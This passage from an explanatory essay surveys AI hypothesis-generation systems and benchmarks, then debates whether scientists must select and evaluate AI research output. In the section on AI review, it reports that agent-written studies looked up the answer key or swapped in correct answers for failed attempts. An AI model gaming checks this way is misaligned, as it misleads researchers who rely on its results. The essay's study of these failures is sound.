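The opposite error is to accept a hypothesis that predicts well but is wrong about the cause. Sengupta and colleagues give an example from speeches in the US Congress, where the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker. The majority party controls the floor and uses this procedural phrase about 3.2 times as often as the minority, and about 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. Once the researchers' system controlled for majority status, the link with party vanished, and in a session with a Democratic majority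 it reversed. This mistake can't be detected with HypoBench's synthetic election data, which contain every combination of features, so no feature can act as a proxy for another.

EXPERIGEN uses two language-model agents. A generator proposes a hypothesis. An experimenter turns it into measurable features, chooses variables to control for, runs a statistical test in code and reports the significance and size of the effect. The generator then revises the hypothesis, and this repeats for several rounds. EXPERIGEN accepts a hypothesis only if it passes a significance threshold that gets stricter as the number of rounds grows.

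A significance test alone would not have caught the error about Congress, because the phrase passed at p < 0.001. HypotheSAEs, a competing method that looks for recurring features in numerical representations of text, accepted the phrase. EXPERIGEN rejected it because its agents went on to test another explanation.

On five HypoBench tasks, with GPT-4o applying the hypotheses, EXPERIGEN beat HypoGeniC by an average of 5.7 points on out-of-distribution data. The gain ranged from 1.0 point on AI-generated stories to 13.6 on stress. On another task, predicting which replies change a Reddit poster's mind, the gain was 16.5 points (77.5% against 61.0%). EXPERIGEN used timestamps to find that the first reply succeeds 19.9% of the time and later ones 9.5%. HypoGeniC cannot make such calculations because it reads examples as text.

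The difference in statistical support is greater. Across ten tasks, EXPERIGEN produced 157 hypotheses that were significant on held-out data, while HypoGeniC produced 37. Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of EXPERIGEN's, compared with 20% to 25% of those from earlier methods.

Sengupta and colleagues tested a variant of EXPERIGEN that changed only the criterion for accepting a hypothesis, requiring 60% accuracy instead of statistical significance. The variant's accuracy on new data was only 2.5 points lower on headlines and 4.8 points lower on reviews, but the number of significant hypotheses fell from 18 to 5 and from 16 to 5, respectively. This count favours the original system, which selects for significance, but the result still shows that a set of hypotheses can predict almost as well when far fewer of them are individually significant.

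Statistical testing still depends on a model's reasoning. Sengupta and colleagues gave the experimenter 20 hypotheses from published studies. With Qwen3-32B, the model they normally use, it correctly validated 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. With o3, it correctly validated 90% and 70%. A test also can't control for a variable that nobody thought of or recorded.

A randomised experiment avoids that problem. EXPERIGEN had generated the hypothesis from past data that centred sign-up forms with a soft shadow get 3.8 times as many sign-ups per visitor. In the trial with the consumer brand, the new design brought 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400. This is strong evidence, but for only one hypothesis about web design. The professors' favourable ratings also cover few hypotheses. Five professors each rated five from a pool of ten, so their 25 ratings cover at most ten hypotheses.

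### Structured data and open-ended hypotheses

*DiscoveryBench* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a system can form hypotheses from measurements already in tables, a later stage of the work than finding features in text. Each task gives the system one or more tables and a goal, such as finding how urban land use affected the invasion of introduced plants in Catalonia. The system writes and runs code, then states its answer as a hypothesis. The benchmark has 264 tasks from published research and 903 synthetic ones.

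The score multiplies three parts: whether the hypothesis applies to the right context, how well its variables match the true ones, and whether it describes their relationship correctly. Superfluous variables lower the score, but they don't affect HDR. The best system, using models from 2024, scored 25 out of 100. Llama-3 scored 11.5 on the real tasks by guessing from the description without the data, so prior knowledge helps here too.

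More recent scores are hard to compare with that result. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) reports scores of 26.9 for GPT-5 Mini and 13.2 for GPT-4o, using a different AI judge. In the original tests, GPT-4o scored up to 24.6 on the real tasks and 15.7 on the synthetic ones.

HypoBench and DiscoveryBench compare answers with a known truth, but an investigator who has only puzzling facts may have several reasonable hypotheses to pursue. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypoArena for that situation. The researchers took 988 cases from research papers, accident reports, company filings and similar documents, and had a model remove the conclusions. Fifteen language models then proposed hypotheses from the remaining facts. An AI judge compared two models' answers at a time, and a statistical model similar to those used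 for chess ratings turned the verdicts into a ranking.

In HypoArena, hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above those taken from the original documents. Domain experts who judged 1,500 comparisons produced almost the same overall ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.98, though agreement was much weaker in biomedicine. The comparisons also separated the models better than scores out of five, because 95% to 98% of the scores in the scientific domains were 4 or higher. But nobody tested the hypotheses, so a false one can win if it looks worth investigating.

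*TruthInsightBench* (2026) bases 80% of its score on the evidence for an agent's two leading claims. A new claim with good support can score as well as one that matches the published finding, while a correct claim without support scores poorly.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

Newer work now uses HypoGeniC as a baseline. In *HypoForge* (2026), a multi-agent system matched reference hypotheses at a rate of 0.648, compared with 0.472 for HypoGeniC. Plain prompts scored 0.516 without examples and 0.522 with them, also higher than HypoGeniC. However, the test started from a research problem and a data source, while HypoGeniC was designed to work from labelled examples.

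*Searching for What Matters* (2026) measures precision, which HDR does not. Its benchmark hides 351 causal hypotheses in tables with millions of rows, along with decoys that can correlate with a cause but have no effect themselves. To check a proposed hypothesis, a program changes the variable in the hidden causal model and measures what happens to the outcome. The hypothesis passes only if it gives the size of the effect to within 10%. The paper's own system, HypAgent, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and achieved a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.51, so more than half of its distinct hypotheses failed the check. The coding agent Claude Code, the strongest alternative overall, reached 0.31 and 0.39.

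HypAgent missed 172 of the hidden hypotheses. In 119 of those cases, it had found a relevant variable but got the form or size of the variable's effect wrong. o3 had the same difficulty on HypoBench, where it found nearly all the features but often misdescribed how they worked together.

Newer models have moved ahead on a different test, *Unsatz* (November 2026), in which agents must work out 80 hidden "worlds" without being told what form the answer takes. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while no other agent solved more than 24. When these two agents tried again, they got the same result on only 78% of the worlds. DeepSeek and Kimi used about as much of their budgets as GPT-6 Astra but solved about a third as many worlds, so budget use does not explain the top two agents' lead.

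## Whether scientists should select and evaluate what AI produces

Systems such as HypoGeniC can write hypotheses for a few dollars, much faster than anyone can test them. In an October 2025 essay, *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, Tan argued that this changes scientists' work but does not make them dispensable. The "AI scientists" of the title are systems that carry out a study from first idea to finished paper without human help. Tan and Haokun Liu, a coauthor of the papers on hypothesis generation, turned the essay into a paper in February 2026.

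### The argument of the essay

Tan's case has four premises:

1. Science has no value in itself. A tree does not care about climate research. What people study, and what they call a breakthrough, depends on human values and needs.
2. Attention, money and experiments are scarce. If AI wrote millions of papers and a few contained real breakthroughs, scientists might never find them. More hypotheses also mean more laboratory and field experiments, which AI does not make cheaper.
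3. Somebody therefore has to decide what to fund, test and read, and these decisions involve ethics and collective priorities as well as intelligence.
4. Nobody can hold an AI system accountable for such a decision, even if it decides well.

Tan concludes that scientists should become selectors and evaluators, while AI widens the search and takes over routine work. A selector decides which ideas, hypotheses and methods deserve resources. An evaluator gathers the information for those decisions, for instance by checking whether a hypothesis is new and feasible or finding errors in AI-written code. Tan wants people to do both "at every step", because researchers learn as they go which directions to pursue or abandon. They must also answer for what they publish and cannot blame the AI.

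Tan also cites the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan on the production-progress paradox: the number of publications has risen steeply while progress has stayed constant or slowed. In Tan's view, progress comes from deep comprehension, which people gain by choosing problems carefully and scrutinising results. Automating that work is like taking a forklift to the gym, because the weights get lifted but nobody gets stronger. Tan would use the forklift to bring in more weights and leave the lifting to people.

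The analogy suits research whose purpose is understanding, but it suits a search for a drug less well, since patients benefit from the drug whether or not anyone got stronger. Tan answers that even with a goal as clear as curing cancer, nobody can run every possible clinical trial, so someone must choose which ones to run. This repeats the argument from scarcity and leaves open whether a person has to do the choosing.

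### What the lab built on this view

The essay also introduced hypogenic.ai, a website meant mainly to help selectors. Its IdeaHub lets scientists rate and discuss research ideas from people and AI, including ideas that have attracted little attention. An assistant helps them develop new ideas. Tan hopes that a record of who recognised a good idea early will earn those people credit, and perhaps guide grant decisions, so that rewards no longer go only to production.

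The lab also runs a weekly contest in which AI agents carry out ideas that people have chosen, which fits the proposed division of labour. But if the agents settle every question that comes up during the work, people select only once, and the essay explicitly calls for them to do more.

Agent4Science is harder to reconcile with the essay. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute describes it as a social network whose participants are AI agents that share papers, review them and debate. People configure the agents, direct them and watch. According to Claw Times, a small news site that cites *Nature*, more than 150 agents have written about 40,000 comments, and people cannot post. (Agents4Science, with an "s", is a separate conference with AI agents as authors and reviewers, which Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*.)

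On Agent4Science, AI agents review papers, which is the evaluator's work. Tan allowed for this in the essay, where he wrote that AI-run venues could surface new ideas and ways of working. The site is also an experiment, and scientists can ignore its debates. But if they began to rely on the agents' opinions to decide what to read, AI would be doing much of the selection, no matter who had configured the agents.

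### The case for autonomous AI scientists

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects AI to become far better at science than people. Clune's team built The AI Scientist, which takes a broad topic, proposes hypotheses, runs experiments on a computer and writes a paper. *Nature* published the work in March 2026. As Scientific American reported in *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review*, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. Reviewers accepted one, which took 15 hours and cost about $140 to produce. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and Clune calls the papers "okay but not great". Clune expects a lot of "slop" at first and then rapid advances, with people curating what AI discovers.

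Clune's forecast resembles Tan's in that a curator also selects. They differ over whether selecting is central to science or is what remains once AI has taken over the rest. People did select in 2025. According to the author contributions in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the team's paper on the system, several members read and validated many AI-generated papers "to select submissions" and checked the code.

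The case for autonomy is stronger in mathematics, where a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can do part of the evaluator's job with almost no human effort. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In October it posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, and the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue against autonomy in the natural sciences but do not dispute it in mathematics.

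Even with a proof assistant, someone must still check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended and judge whether the theorem matters. Not every manuscript had a formal proof, and Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 the next day because of a sign error. Checking is also much slower in most sciences. Bisht and colleagues give the example of new battery materials, where making one candidate can take months and the result still needs interpretation.

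In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose which experiments to run, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. With these choices, it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, although Tan had called human intuition critical when resources are limited.

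In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) go further and challenge the first premise. They propose turning curiosity, interest and understanding into computable objectives that do not depend on a human point of view. An artificial scientist could then rank questions by its own standard. Tan could reply that people would still have to decide whether the answers were worth paying for.

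### Every step, or only the goals?

The first premise, that human values determine what is worth knowing, implies that people should set the goals of science, but not that they should choose every experiment. In many research choices, the options differ only in how likely they are to answer the question. If a model makes these choices better than an expert, people can leave them to the model, and human values will still determine what is worth knowing.

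But some choices in the middle of a project are also choices between values. In the battery example, someone who tells a system to look for materials that conduct well gives less weight to whether the materials can be manufactured or recycled, and the system's search follows that priority. A surprising result can also change what people want from the project, and they then need to reconsider its goal. Tan's argument is therefore convincing when the options serve different goals, which can happen at any stage, and much weaker when they are different ways to reach the same goal.

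*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which coding agents take over implementation while people specify the task, how to measure success and the standards that work must meet at each stage. The agents cheaply screen many directions on their own, and people then guide the most promising ones through to verified contributions.

Tan already answers results like TasteVal in the essay, by arguing that skill at choosing does not make an AI system accountable for its choices. This is true, but a person can be accountable without making every choice. The head of a laboratory answers for many experiments that other people designed. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Claude models designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the studies under the direction of one human author, who "is responsible for the work" and so is accountable in the ordinary sense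 despite having delegated most of the research.

Such responsibility is only nominal unless the person can find out whether the work is sound. In that project, the main study went through 21 rounds of review, and the twentieth still found substantive problems. The fourth premise therefore supports having scientists evaluate what AI produces more strongly than it supports having them select it. Even evaluation may become harder to keep under human control. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that scientists may soon rely on AI strategies they do not fully understand and judge them by their goals and results, which would be the forklift problem on a large scale.

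### Where agents still fall short

The most direct evidence for Tan comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), in which researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The scientists who wrote the unpublished papers graded the results and rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents misjudged what makes research publishable, responded unimaginatively to design flaws and failed to abandon dead ends. They also managed resources badly and drifted from their instructions. A second model with different software repeated these failures.

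Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. Still, most of the failures were in selection, which seems to contradict TasteVal. Part of the explanation may be that newer models are better. The tests also differed, since TasteVal measured how efficiently a model used experiments on a set task, while these agents had to decide what would count as a worthwhile answer and when to give up on an approach.

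*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a much larger experiment, which ended in November 2026. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. In their largest field, on how models keep learning without forgetting, 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 90% of human papers. This comparison favours people because the human papers had all passed review at major conferences. In a blinded comparison with matched human preprints, two AI judges scored the agents' studies only 0.39 points lower on novelty on a ten-point scale, and about two points higher on rigour.

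The agents were bad at interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed. Seeing one another's scores also made agents converge on an early leader instead of exploring. The same could happen on any platform where agents or people rate ideas, including IdeaHub.

Other work also suggests that AI may not widen the search as much as Tan hopes. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that their answers converged. They also cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, while the range of topics covered by science as a whole shrank by 4.63%. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a large evaluation that involved working scientists and used their conclusion as the paper's title, *Contemporary AI lacks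 the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. These findings support having humans select what AI produces, but they also cast doubt on the assumption that AI will give them a broad range to select from.

### Scarce attention and the "review death spiral"

The second premise has gained support since 2025. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October. Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University notes in a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), that the journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days and now receives as many in 19.

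*AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral* (Liu and Tan, 2026) argues that limiting submissions is not the answer, because quotas favour established researchers and do not make reviews more accurate. The paper extends a model by Carl Bergstrom and Kevin Gross. In the model, too many submissions overload reviewers and make their reviews less accurate, which gives weak papers a better chance of acceptance and leads researchers to submit more of them.

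In the model, an author submits a paper if *v* × P ≥ *c*, where *v* is the value of acceptance, P the chance of it and *c* the cost of submitting. Reviewers see the paper's quality plus random error. The variance of that error is

σ²(S) = σ₀² × (1 + α × max(0, S/K − 1))

Here *S* is the share of potential authors who submit, *K* is the reviewers' capacity, σ₀² is the error variance when reviewers are not overloaded, and α sets how fast this variance grows with overload. The table gives the results of four scenarios, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

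| Scenario | Cost *c* | Base error σ₀² | Share submitting | Average accepted quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.20 | 0.06 | 53% | 0.447 |
| AI mainly helps authors | 0.08 | 0.07 | 99.9% | 0.346 |
| AI mainly helps reviewers | 0.18 | 0.02 | 46% | 0.481 |
| AI helps both | 0.14 | 0.04 | 70% | 0.422 |

As the cost falls, submissions rise slowly at first and then jump to nearly 100% at a critical point. After this collapse, doubling the reviewers' capacity does not restore the system, but roughly halving the base error does. Liu and Tan conclude that reviews must become more precise, and that only AI can achieve this at scale.

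They chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to any conference. One assumption also exaggerates the damage. The venue accepts a fixed share of submissions, so when nearly twice as many authors submit, it accepts nearly twice as many papers, and average quality would fall somewhat even if reviewers made no errors. If the number of places were fixed instead, growing competition would discourage some weak submissions. The model shows why accurate reviewing matters, but it does not address whether AI can provide it.

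### Can AI help people evaluate?

Human review is a low standard to match. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in manuscripts. AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as one another, so a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. Different models can also disagree sharply. Torres (2026), in the newsletter *No. 032*, mentions a study in which models' recommendations on whether to accept the same papers varied by a factor of six.

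AI review works better when the reviewer examines the code. In the experiment with 936 agents, referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An agent that read the code of three other submissions found a serious fault in each. In one, the program looked up the answer key, and in another it replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A person who read only the finished paper could easily miss such faults. Since an agent found them, the episode is evidence that science needs evaluators, but not that all of them must be human.

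Tan's lab has taken the same approach. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), its MechEvalAgent checked 30 studies of the inner workings of AI models, some conducted by people and some by AI agents, and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. But in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors with access to code and logs still overlooked errors when the relevant evidence was hard to find in a long record.

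The lab also released OpenAIReview, a free tool that comments on papers. In *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open*, Tan (2026) compared it with Refine, another AI reviewer, on four papers. The most thorough version produced 247 comments, which covered 44% of the 52 problems Refine had raised, and cost about $4 a paper. Agreement with another AI tool does not show that the comments are right, and Tan says good ways to evaluate AI reviews do not yet exist. Tan recommends the tool for helping authors improve their work but is cautious about using AI to decide what to publish, which should stay under human oversight.

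Hullman doubts that human oversight is a sufficient safeguard. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), Hullman separates checks of basic integrity, such as looking for invented citations, from checks presented as measures of scientific value, such as whether a result is statistically significant or replicates. Researchers will work to pass the second kind and neglect what it cannot detect, such as better theory. Hullman names Tan and Liu among those who would let people decide how to weigh the AI's warnings. But if the developers cannot say what a warning implies about a paper, reviewers are unlikely to know either, and people tend to rely too much on what a system shows them.

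Hullman calculated from a model of 100 psychology replications that a reviewer with no further information who assumes a reported effect has the right direction is correct 78.3% of the time. Knowing whether the result was significant and whether it replicated does not improve that decision, but it does help identify studies with a strong signal relative to noise.

Hullman and Tan agree in part. Hullman does not want to ban AI from reviewing, and Tan cites Hullman's work when warning against a system that accepts only robust but boring results. Hullman asks developers to state which quality a check is meant to reveal, which decision it should inform and how it could mislead. This request also applies to Tan's lab, because Hullman's survey lists the lab's MechEvalAgent paper among those that propose replicability, robustness and statistical significance as signs of good research.
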